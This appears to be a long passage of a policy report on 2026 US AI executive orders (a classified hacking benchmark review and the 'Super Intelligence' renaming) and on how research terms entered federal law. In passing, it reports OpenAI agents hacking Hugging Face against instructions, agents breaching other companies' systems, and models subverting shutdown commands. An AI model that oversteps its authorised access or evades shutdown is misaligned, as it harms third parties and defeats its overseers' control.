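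METR estimated that Anthropic's models as of November 2026 were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, and that most of the speedup came from using AI in research and development. Using AI would therefore have raised the pace to more than about 1.5 times the earlier one on its own. Whether that means research was "greatly" accelerated is a matter of opinion, and a judge might well give a defendant the benefit of the doubt in a criminal case.

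Reason argues that the doubt hardly matters, because "automate" needs no adverb. But a developer could still reply that its models automate many tasks within the process while people direct the whole. The sponsors' press release weakens that defense, since it says that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". It also says that they can get around restrictions to hack into computers, another trait on the list, and OpenAI would have trouble denying that one after July.

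When he unveiled the bill, Casar said it would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. He is right about software that reads X-rays, which has none of the traits he and Sanders described. His statement does not rebut the charge about frontier models, and the sponsors hardly meant it to, because pausing advanced AI is one of the bill's stated aims. Reason is right that the title names a future technology while the operative text covers existing ones.

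The sponsors' summary suggests that companies could comply by removing dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, under the new department's supervision. Developers might do this for hacking or weapons design with filters or further training, though users often find ways around both. Removing the ability to speed up AI research would be much harder, because much of that research is ordinary programming.

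## Security reviews and the order to say "Super Intelligence", 2026

While Congress debated these bills, President Trump signed two orders that changed the federal vocabulary again. The June order set up a voluntary review of AI models that are unusually good at hacking, and it never uses the word "safe". In September he told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

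### What makes a model "covered"

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. The order is mostly about defending computers. It gives agencies 30 days to start strengthening their networks and directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse through which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate the search for software flaws and the release of fixes.

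Section 3 of the order introduces the "covered frontier model", a model whose "advanced cyber capabilities" reach a threshold. The order does not define those capabilities or set the threshold. It required the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks, to develop a "classified benchmarking process" within 60 days. The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other security officials and the President's science adviser.

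NIST has a minor role. The three lead agencies must consult the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, when designing the process, but the order does not list the department among those the NSA director consults. The order also does not mention CAISI, although the 2025 AI Action Plan had put it in charge of testing frontier models for national security risks.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks. For hacking, testers might give a model 200 programs with known flaws and count how many it breaks into. The result depends heavily on the rules. Suppose a model succeeds in one attempt out of ten on each program, and each attempt is independent of the others. With a single attempt per program, it will break into about 10 percent of them. With ten attempts, the share rises to

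1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65 percent.

If the threshold were 50 percent, the same model could score far below or well above it. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but a company that does not know the tasks, the number of attempts or the threshold cannot work out its result in advance. Keeping the tasks secret is reasonable, because developers could otherwise train their models on them and attackers could learn which flaws worry the government most.

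The order also tells the Homeland Security Department to help state governments, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software is as useful to the hospital as to a criminal, so the label "covered" marks a model as both dangerous and worth sharing with defenders.

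### Thirty days of voluntary access

The order asks officials to design a framework with AI companies that would let a developer do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners

The 30 days therefore come before a limited release, not necessarily a public one. A developer that planned to give a model to selected banks and power companies on October 1 could give officials access from September 1. The order sets no interval between the limited release and a general one. A draft from May, which the White House abandoned, had 90 days instead of 30.

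The order does not say what happens if officials find something alarming during the review. They can warn the developer, but section 3 says nothing in it authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models.

Trump says he kept the review voluntary because the United States leads in AI partly by refusing to burden companies with regulation. The order also says that advanced AI makes the country stronger but introduces "new national security considerations". The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), credits him with eliminating the Biden administration's "overreaching and harmful AI policies". But his June order invites companies to give the government early notice of powerful models, similar to the notice he ended in January 2025.

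### No "safe", three times "secure"

The order does not contain the words "safe", "safety", "trustworthy", "robust" or "control". "Secure" appears three times and "cybersecurity" eight times, once as part of an agency's name. "Trusted" appears twice, but it describes the organizations that get early access, not the AI.

The order does not define "secure", and the word has moved away from its recent federal meaning. In Biden's 2024 national security memorandum, AI security meant protecting AI systems themselves. The 2026 order mentions protecting American inventions from theft, but its section headed "Secure Frontier Model Deployment" is mainly about the harm a model could do to other people's computers. Biden's 2023 order had treated that harm as part of safety.

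Journalists still used the older word, "safety". When the administration finished the framework in August, Reuters ran the headline *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026), although the article's first sentence called them "voluntary cybersecurity tests".

The table compares the trigger for review with the one for reporting on dual-use foundation models in Executive Order 14110.

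| | Order 14110, section 4.2 (2023) | Order 14409, section 3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 if the data were mainly biological | Hacking ability above a classified threshold |
| Who can tell | The company, before training starts | The NSA director, once there is a model to test |
| Main dangers | Weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication | Cyberattacks |
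| Developer's part | Had to report training plans, protection of weights and test results | May offer access for up to 30 days |

Three hypothetical models show how the coverage of the 2023 and 2026 orders differs. The first took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and writes well but is poor at hacking. The second took 5 × 10^25 operations and is excellent at finding software flaws. The third took 10^24 operations, learned mainly from DNA sequences, and could help someone design a dangerous virus. The 2023 order would have required reports on the first and third but not the second. The 2026 order would probably cover only the second.

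The 2026 trigger is better for hacking because it directly measures the ability that worries officials, but the order has no equivalent test for biology. CAISI can still examine the third model if its developer agrees.

Neither trigger measures whether a model does what its operators want. A benchmark of hacking ability would probably have flagged the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, but only for being able to hack, not for hacking against instructions. The order's section on crime directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The July break-in left no obvious person to prosecute, because federal hacking law generally requires intent.

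### The framework nobody published

The 60-day deadline fell on August 1, and the White House says it finished the framework that day. On August 3 an official confirmed this and said companies would discuss the framework at the White House the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official gave no details. Rozen reported that the announcement came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. She could not learn how the government would report results or what it would measure.

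On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had still not released the text. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes abuses of executive power, had requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). The group wanted to know what the framework contained, which companies were taking part and what legal authority it rested on. The government soon handed over 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that officials had blacked out nearly everything of substance.

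National security explains only part of this secrecy. The order calls for a classified benchmark but does not require anyone to classify the framework, which sets the terms on which companies deal with the government. Officials could publish those terms, such as who may apply and how long a review lasts, without revealing any test questions.

The secrecy may also favor large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the text published, and that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of its preview. A company that has read the rules can plan its releases around them, while a rival has to guess. Protect Democracy says the framework covers models whose code is not public, so some open-source developers may fall outside it, but they cannot be sure without the text.

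Critics also doubt that the review is voluntary. Allen wrote that the executive branch is now "choosing which companies can release their products". On October 13, Conner (2026) called the review a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. He noted that the public still did not know which models it covers or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

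Section 3 of the order disclaims any licensing power, which counts against calling the review a license, but the disclaimer covers only that section. It does not stop an official from suggesting that a company with government contracts would be wise to take part, and Allen points out that the administration has retaliated against AI companies before. The published order does not settle whether a developer can decline without being penalized. A secret voluntary review is worse for companies than a license in one respect, because a license applicant can normally read the criteria and challenge a refusal in court.

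### The order to say "Super Intelligence"

On September 29 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). He had settled on "Super Intelligence" after offering "Extreme Intelligence" and "Supreme Intelligence" as alternatives in a poll on X, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had used "SI" at the United Nations Security Council six days before the order.

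The order requires executive departments and agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory materials, to the "maximum extent permitted by law". *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the order does not change existing regulations, contracts or grants. Names that Congress wrote into law, such as the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative, stay the same. The order also says that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms "in any applicable setting", but it gives agencies no deadline for the switch, according to *The government stops saying AI* (2026), Inside the Suits' running log of the change.

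The order's definition of "Super Intelligence" adds nothing to the law. It covers the same technologies and systems as "artificial intelligence" in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), the definition from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. These include spam filters and the software that scores disability claims for fraud.

That definition fits badly with the reasons Trump gave. The order says that today's frontier systems do far more than imitate human intelligence, that they "amplify human ingenuity", and that the technology far exceeds what people imagined when the term "artificial intelligence" came into use. Those claims concern only a few of the strongest models, but the new name also applies to spam filters. The claim about what people imagined is doubtful too, because the researchers who coined the old term in 1955 already hoped that machines could simulate every feature of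 intelligence.

On December 4 Trump gave a simpler reason: "It's not artificial, it's super." He added that it might sometimes be "too super" and that people should be a little careful. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) also quotes the head of an AI company, who defends the name because it acknowledges where the industry is heading. That is a better reason to use the name for future systems than for everything agencies use now.

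### The missing legislative proposal

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order gave Kratsios 60 days, until November 28, to propose a definition of Super Intelligence for Congress to enact. His proposal was to include possible changes to the existing definition of AI. He also had to recommend other steps for bringing the term into use across the executive branch.

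No proposal had become public by early December. That is only weak evidence that Kratsios missed the deadline, because the order requires him to send the language to the President, not to publish it. Wiley expects any proposal to affect several laws that use the current definition, including the 2020 initiative act, the CHIPS and Science Act, and the authorizations for NIST's standards work and for research at the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department.

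A change to the laws would matter far more than the order. Replacing "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" would leave every program's scope the same, but if Congress also defined the new term in those laws as only the most capable systems, an agency could lose its authority to fund research on ordinary software.

### The accord

The White House announced an agreement with technology companies on the same day as the order. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vice President Vance used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

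On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force and referred to a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence." Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, was to lead the force, and its members would include Vance and the Treasury secretary, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Inside the Suits checked the White House website the next evening and found neither the accord's text nor an order creating the force, so readers could not see there what the companies had promised about safety or alignment.

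That makes the accord hard to compare with the companies' 2023 commitments, which were also voluntary but which the White House published.

### How agencies complied

Government websites changed slowly at first. On October 2, AI.gov used "AI" 45 times and did not use "Super Intelligence", and the White House menu still read "Lead the World in AI". By October 29, Inside the Suits found, AI.gov had become SI.gov and no longer used "AI". The White House menu read "Lead the World in SI", though one link to AI.gov remained.

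The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), the fact sheet for the order, also applied the name to earlier policies. It called a policy framework from March the "National Super Intelligence Policy Framework" and referred to the Biden administration's "SI policies", a phrase that does not appear in documents from 2023. It did not change the title of the AI Action Plan.

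The State Department was more careful. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes an October cable that extended the term to emails, speeches, websites and official titles but left legal language and historical records unchanged. NIST also said it was updating its communications, which matters because companies and foreign standards bodies use its documents.

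Other agencies adopted the new terms unevenly, according to Newsroom America, which summarized reporting by MIT Technology Review. A day after the order, the Pentagon used the old terms to announce a project. The Department of Health and Human Services did not use the new ones in recent press releases. The National Institutes of Health put up banners warning visitors that they might see both sets of terms. Immigration and Customs Enforcement did use the new wording when it asked companies to build "SI-powered" surveillance for detention facilities.

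By December 6, Giella judged that officials had mostly complied, although "Super Intelligence" and "AI" often appeared together. A State Department page described one initiative as its flagship effort on Super Intelligence and then used "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, and half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names. Scientists probably chose those names, so they are poor evidence that officials defied the order.

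Trump treated the use of "Super Intelligence" as a matter of loyalty. On October 27 he criticized *The Wall Street Journal* for not using the term and promised to ban "AI" in all relevant documents "and everything else". He has called people who keep the old term "the enemy". An executive order cannot control which words a newspaper uses, and no official has explained what the promised ban would add to the order. But some critics worry that the term has become a political test, because contractors who depend on federal money might adopt it anyway.

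California refused openly. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it.

### One name for a spam filter and a superhuman machine

Before the order, Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* that Trump was rebranding AI with a term researchers already used for AI that exceeds the best human abilities. The Sanders-Casar bill, which would ban "artificial superintelligence", uses a third meaning, which is broader than the researchers' but closer to it than to Trump's. The table applies all three meanings to some examples.

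| System | "Super Intelligence" in agency documents | "Artificial superintelligence" in the ban bill | "Superintelligence" in research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Yes | No | No |
| AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI that beats the best people in nearly every field | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The President's term, "Super Intelligence", differs from the researchers' "superintelligence" in its capital letters and space, which can't be heard in speech. Writers don't always keep the difference in print either. A Federal Trade Commission press release wrote "superintelligence" as one word.

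The order governs only what executive agencies write. If Congress passed the ban bill, the bill's definition would govern the ban, and an executive order could not alter that definition. A judge asked to apply the ban to a spam filter would use the bill's definition and dismiss the case. Until Congress passes the bill, its definition has no legal effect. Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for privacy professionals, treats the order as a terminology problem for companies' governance programs that leaves legal definitions unchanged.

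The new term can still cause harm when a document uses it without defining it. Suppose a federal contract signed in November requires the contractor to get approval before using SI to process claimants' medical records. The contractor's engineers understand superintelligence to mean a machine that does not exist yet, so they decide the clause does not apply to their chatbot and paste in 5,000 records. A court would probably side with the agency, because the order and its definition are public, but the engineers would already have shared the records. A sentence in the contract citing section 9401(3) would have prevented the mistake.

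Future statutes are another risk. If Congress used "superintelligence" in a law without defining it, a court would look for the word's ordinary meaning when the law passed, and a lawyer could cite thousands of federal web pages that use nearly the same term for any AI. If the law banned superintelligence, the lawyer should lose, because a ban that covered spam filters would be absurd and technical terms usually keep their technical meaning. A law that only required companies to report on superintelligence would be a harder case, because the broad reading would be burdensome but not absurd.

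The order's new name for AI has already confused political debate. On November 6 Trump wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence". A researcher would take this as support for the technology Sanders wants to ban, but in the order's terms it is ordinary support for AI. In the first week of December Sanders again urged Congress to ban superintelligence, and a voter who knew the word only from federal websites could think he meant mail-sorting software. The new name makes his proposal sound far more extreme than it is, though nothing in the order or the accounts of it suggests that Trump chose it for this reason.

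The order also makes warnings harder to convey. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has written that it is hard to imagine people keeping control of superintelligence far more capable than they are in every field. An official who shared that worry would have to explain what she meant by "superintelligence" in every memo, because colleagues would otherwise take the word to mean AI in general.

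Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, predicted on December 1 that Congress would not use "SI" for AI unless it was referring to a frontier language model that was "close to" superintelligence or had already reached it. That usage would fit the order's stated reasons better than the order's own definition, because those reasons are about frontier systems. It would still not match the researchers' usage, and someone would have to define "close to."

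## Whether legal usage followed research usage

When Trump renamed AI "Super Intelligence", he gave agencies a term that researchers already used for something else. Most federal words for the aims of AI policy came into use more gradually, and it is less clear whether officials and researchers mean the same things by them. Analysts have tried to find out by counting words in research papers and reading samples of those papers.

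### Thirteen policy words in research papers

The largest study, *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI* by Probasco, Toney and Curlee (2023), came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. They started with the terms in NIST's risk framework, dropped "valid" and "accurate", which almost any AI paper might use, and added "trust", for a total of 13 terms. They searched the English titles and abstracts of 2.3 million AI papers from 2010 to 2021 and found at least one of the terms in 322,209, or 14 percent. Reliability and robustness were the most common, followed by safety.

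One study compared NIST's definition of each term with how the term was used in the titles and abstracts of the 50 most cited papers for it from 2021, 650 papers in all. The definitions matched research usage well for privacy and robustness but much less well for some other terms.

| Term | Papers using the policy sense | Main other use |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Nearly all | None common |
| Resilience | Two-thirds | AI that makes something else resilient, such as a supply chain |
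| Reliability | More than half | AI that makes something else reliable, such as a tunnel-boring machine |
| Safety | About half | AI that makes something else safer, such as a building site |
| Bias | About a third, on race or gender | Technical parts of a model, as in "weights and biases" |
| Security | About a third | AI for cybersecurity |

One of the safety papers, for example, describes software that detects whether people are wearing safety helmets. According to the study's summary, most of the safety and security papers matched NIST's sense, but the detailed review found that only about half of the safety papers did, and fewer of the security papers.

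All these shares are rough. Even with a random sample of 50 papers, a result of one-half would have a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.14,

or 14 percentage points, and the most cited papers are not a random sample. Probasco and colleagues also say that their sample may not represent the rest.

Researchers usually claimed that a method was more robust than another, not that it was robust enough. A law that required "robust" AI would need a minimum level of robustness, which their papers seldom give.

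In a follow-up study, *Who Cares About Trust?*, Toney and Probasco (2023) looked at clusters of papers that cite one another and identified the 18 in which at least a quarter of the papers used one of the 13 terms. Six of the 18 were about adversarial attacks. In the largest fast-growing cluster, where "robustness" was the leading term, the share of papers using any of the terms rose from 25 to 57 percent after about 2017. But "robustness" also appeared in 8,758 clusters across AI research, compared with 958 for "fairness".

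Researchers in every field therefore use "robustness" as general praise for their methods, and the word also names a specialty concerned with attackers. NIST's definition fits the general use, but an official who asked robustness specialists for advice would mostly hear about attackers.

*Trust Issues* (Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco, 2024) compared the same papers with ten policy documents from Australia, Canada, Japan, Britain and the United States. The American documents were Trump's 2020 order on trustworthy AI and OMB's memorandum M-21-06. Officials in all five countries wrote about accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. Researchers rarely mentioned accountability, which appeared in 276 papers in 2021, compared with 14,812 for reliability.

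Toney-Wails and colleagues concluded that the definitions differ only modestly, and that the two groups differ mostly in what they focus on. That is plausible, but the gap over accountability is probably more than a difference in focus. Accountability describes people and organizations, as one commenter told NIST, so a scientist who tests models has little to measure. Most of the highly cited papers on accountability discussed the concept without proposing a way to achieve it.

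These studies can show how common a word is and how often its senses agree, but not who borrowed from whom. NIST published its framework in January 2023, after every paper in the count, so none of them could have followed it. NIST had taken its definitions of "safe" and "robust" from standards bodies, and many researchers probably learned the words from the same engineering tradition. The search also began with policy words, and its 13 terms did not include "alignment", "red-teaming" or "loss of control", so the count could not show whether law took those terms from research.

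### Newer counts of safety research

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* used a keyword search to count papers on "responsible AI" at six leading conferences. It found 1,521 in 2025, up from 1,278 in 2024. Papers on security and safety rose from 276 in 2023 to 641 in 2025, and papers on fairness and bias rose from 212 to 462. Fairness research kept growing in 2025, while the Trump administration was removing fairness from federal guidance.

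That is weak evidence that researchers ignored the change. Many of the 2025 papers were under way before Trump took office, and most of the authors work outside the United States. China contributed to 812 of the 2025 papers and the United States to 394.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify 55,794 papers accepted at three large machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, based on their titles and abstracts. The model classed 2,328 of them as safety research. The share of safety papers rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026, whereas Stanford found that the share of responsible AI papers at the general conferences had stayed near 8 percent since 2019.

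The two results can both be right because they measure different things. Stanford's category includes fairness, privacy and explainability, which researchers were already studying in 2019. The safety count mostly excludes these and covers subjects such as deception by models, which hardly existed as a research area then.

Definitions matter even more in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety*, a page that tracks journal and conference articles from CSET's data. The Observatory wrote its own definition of AI safety research because no authoritative one existed. The page lists 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 with an American author, about 21 percent of an implied world total of roughly 56,000. Anyone who says that Congress followed "the safety literature" has to say which of these bodies of work they mean.

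The safety count included 657 papers on interpretability, 457 on alignment training, 298 on adversarial robustness and 286 on red-teaming, but 34 on scheming and deception and 9 on AI control. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill of 2025 nevertheless defined "scheming behavior" and "loss-of-control scenario". Its drafters took up worries that were prominent among specialists but rare in conference proceedings. The count leaves out reports and online posts, where much safety research appears, so it understates the number of specialists.

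### What Congress enacted

AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policy documents, allows a similar count for federal law. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* covers 147 AI provisions that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, most of them in defense authorization acts. Security was the most common risk-related subject, followed by reliability and safety, which are also among the most common words in the research papers.

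The resemblance is partly superficial. AGORA labels provisions by topic, whatever words Congress used. Its "safety" label covers both provisions on military systems that must work without GPS and a review of defenses against AI-enabled biological attacks. Most of the 147 provisions commission studies, support research or bring people together, and very few place requirements on AI systems. Congress can order a study of safety without defining safety, so it had little reason to copy a researcher's definition.

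The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, a newer analysis, covers bills and guidance as well as statutes. It used a language model to rate about 1,000 documents, mostly American, in the AGORA archive as of March 2026. In its ratings, security weaknesses, robustness, privacy and transparency got the most attention. Risks from many AI agents acting together were among the least covered, four months before about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Researchers had also neglected the subject, with only 45 papers in the safety count.

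The ratings are rough. The model tended to find coverage wherever a document used governance language, and the analysts advise against relying on its results for "governance failure", a category it misapplied. The pilot compared five models with six human reviewers on only six documents, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*.

### Seven terms and how long they took

Counting subjects does not show when a term moved from research into federal text. The dates below are for early, prominent uses. Agencies publish so much that earlier federal examples of several terms probably exist, so the lags are approximate.

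| Term | Early research use | Early federal use | Lag | Did the meaning survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | August 2021, Stanford report that coined it | October 2023, Order 14110 | 2 years | Partly; narrowed to large, dangerous models |
| Red-teaming of AI | February 2018, report on malicious uses of AI | March 2021, National Security Commission on AI | 3 years | Mostly; later widened to discriminatory outputs |
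| Adversarial robustness | December 2013, paper on altered images | June 2019, federal research plan | 5½ years | Yes in research plans, no in NIST's definition of "robust" |
| Interpretability | By December 2013 | January 2021, National AI Initiative Act | At least 7 years | Undefined in the act; NIST chose one of several meanings |
| Alignment | 2014, as "value alignment" | October 2016, federal research plan | 2 years | Yes in 2016, no in the 2025 Action Plan |
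| Loss of control | 2014, as "the control problem" | October 2023, as "evasion of human control" | 9 years | Partly; a 2025 bill stretched it to ordinary errors |
| Frontier model | July 2023, paper on regulating "frontier AI" | July 2023, companies' White House commitments | 2 weeks | Partly; a 2026 order narrowed it to hacking ability |

"Foundation model" is the clearest case of borrowing. The Stanford report defined it as a model trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, that people can adapt to many tasks. Order 14110 repeated the parts about broad data and self-supervision, then added its conditions on size and danger. The Stanford report counted BERT, a 2018 Google language model with at most about 340 million parameters, as a foundation model, but the order would not have covered it. Officials had good reason to narrow the term, since they wanted reports on dangerous models,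 not every model that many people build upon.

Researchers had hardly used the term "frontier model" before it entered policy. The July 2023 paper proposed regulation, and staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped write it, along with academics and think-tank researchers. Two weeks later, leading companies used "frontier" in their commitments at the White House. The word describes a model's position relative to other models, which changes as newer ones appear. Drafters therefore had to replace it with something they could measure, such as 10^26 operations in the FRONTIER Act or a hacking benchmark in the June 2026 order.

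The looser use is still common. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the FRONTIER Act alongside an OpenAI proposal on "frontier AI" and a statement by 1,386 employees of "frontier AI companies". A company could be "frontier" in the employees' sense without having a covered frontier model, for instance if its strongest model were poor at hacking.

Researchers had no single meaning of "interpretability" for the law to follow. Some use the word for explaining one decision, such as why a model rejected a loan application, and others for working out what the parts of a neural network do. Many treat it as a synonym of "explainability". Probasco and colleagues note that Amazon's definitions of the two words are nearly the reverse of NIST's. NIST used "interpretability" for what an output means to the person who receives it, whereas the 2025 Action Plan's use of the word is closer to the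 research on networks' inner workings.

Drafters seem to have followed research most closely when researchers had already written a one-sentence definition, as the Stanford group had. Loss of control had no comparable one-sentence definition, and the Senate drafters defined it with a long list while the House drafters left it undefined.

### How the words reached officials

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was an early route for research usage into federal law. Congress created it in the same 2018 defense act that first defined AI. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the 15 members, who included research leaders from Microsoft and Google. The commission's final report in March 2021 urged defense and intelligence agencies to set up dedicated red teams that would try to break AI systems. Congress adopted many of the commission's recommendations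 in later defense acts. The commission's preferred phrase for trust, "justified confidence", did not replace "trustworthy", even though it deals better with the objection that people may trust things that don't deserve it.

Anyone could comment on NIST's drafts, but the process favored people with the time and skill to mark them up. Although comments changed some passages, the definitions of "safe" and "robust" came from international standards, whose committees include few machine-learning researchers. This helps explain why "robust" has the broad sense in NIST's framework and why the narrow sense is more visible in research plans, which scientists at funding agencies help to write.

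Company commitments influenced legal usage faster. In July 2023 companies promised to red-team their models, and within about three months Order 14110 had defined red-teaming and required some developers to report the results. Officials had little experience with such tests by then, so the practices of companies that had already run them were a natural starting point.

Fellowships put people who knew the research vocabulary into the offices that write bills. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy is a foundation financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Many of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit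 that places technical experts in government. According to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favorable account written for donors, everyone who completed the fellowship stayed in policy or public service, so their influence can outlast the placement.

Open Philanthropy also paid for research. Of the 2,328 safety papers counted, 120 acknowledge its support, compared with 10 for the next philanthropic funder. It therefore supported both some of the people who developed these terms and some who advised officials on how to use them.

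### The dispute over access

Critics said that this gave one research community too much influence. Fortune (2023) quoted Bordelon's report that the network was pushing Washington to focus on long-term risks, which critics feared would divert Congress from more immediate rules. Deborah Raji, who studies AI accountability, objected to licensing advanced models, which some people in the network favored. According to *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, a hostile account in the conservative magazine The New American, she argued that only a few companies could meet the requirements, so a license would entrench them. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies in which their funders have a stake.

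Horizon replied that its program does not pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for ideology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. An Open Philanthropy spokesman called Horizon a separate organization and dismissed the concern that the foundation had a say in choosing, training or placing fellows.

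Horizon's reply addresses how the institute selects fellows but not who applies. A program known for its ties to people worried about catastrophic risk will attract applicants who share that worry, even if nobody asks about it. Still, we can't tell which words a fellow wrote from who pays her salary. A better test would compare AI bills from offices that had fellows with bills from similar offices that didn't, before and after the fellows arrived.

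More than one community had access to federal policymakers, so the charge that only one did is too strong. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who studies fairness in algorithms, helped write the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights while he worked at the White House. Fairness researchers' concerns also shaped M-24-10, which bound agencies more tightly than Order 14110 bound AI companies. Technology companies had access through a fellowship program too. The American Association for the Advancement of Science ran a group of congressional AI fellows with support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia, according to a news article reposted on belfry.rip, a discussion forum.

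The critics have a stronger case that Congress gave some researchers more attention than others. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found 2,874 papers purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 on both, so neither field was fringe. Yet bills in Congress from 2025 on took far more of their new vocabulary from safety than from ethics.

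Roytburg and Miller also found that 83 percent of collaborations were between authors in the same category, which suggests that an adviser from one field may know few people in the other. This figure probably exaggerates the divide, because 51 percent of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had published work that touched on both subjects.

The dispute was also about what the access achieved. By December 2026 Congress had not enacted a licensing requirement, and after 2025 the executive branch dropped many of the terms that researchers had brought in. The network's clearest success may have been the reporting duty in Order 14110, which lasted less than 15 months. The later FRONTIER Act echoes Raji's objection to licensing by putting its heaviest duties on the largest developers.

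### Policy words that researchers took up

Words also moved from government to research. "Red team" came from the American military, which used it during the Cold War for a group that plays the enemy. Computer security specialists borrowed it for people who break into a client's network with permission, and AI researchers later adopted it. Order 14110 brought the term back to government in 2023 by defining "AI red-teaming", which had a wider meaning than the military term.

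"Explainable AI" is a stronger case. The phrase appeared in a 2004 paper about an army training simulator, but it became common after DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a program with that name in 2016. The cluster of papers on explainable AI grew quickly from about 2017, according to Toney and Probasco. Most of the highly cited 2021 papers that used "explainable" used it in this phrase. Researchers had published an influential method for explaining a model's predictions earlier in 2016, so DARPA did not create the interest by itself, but it gave the field its usual name.

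Researchers adopted "trustworthy" more slowly. In 2019 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which runs a major conference, included only two of the policy terms, explainability and security, in its official keywords for authors. By 2021 it included ten, among them accountability, fairness and safety. The International Conference on Machine Learning used "Trustworthy Machine Learning" as a heading in its 2023 call for papers. Roytburg and Miller's sample includes a conference called Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, a name similar to that of the National Science Foundation's older cybersecurity program.

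Scholars also organized research around the word "trustworthy". The *Taxonomy of Trustworthiness for Artificial Intelligence*, from the University of California, Berkeley, compares existing frameworks and links the properties of trustworthy AI to international standards. *Trust and Trustworthy AI*, published in *Risk Analysis* in 2024, sets out a research agenda. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a September 2026 paper on systems that act with little supervision, still used the word after "safety" had been dropped from the names of federal bodies, and noted that NIST's framework was still in effect.

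Some federal terms stayed in use after the documents that introduced them were revoked. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) quoted the definition of a dual-use foundation model two months after Trump had revoked the order that contained it. The paper argues for regulating agents by how autonomously they operate, but it also cites a California bill that used the order's threshold of 10^26 operations. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the FRONTIER Act use the same number, which officials had meant to be temporary.

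## Research money under the words trustworthy, fair and safe, 2018 to 2024

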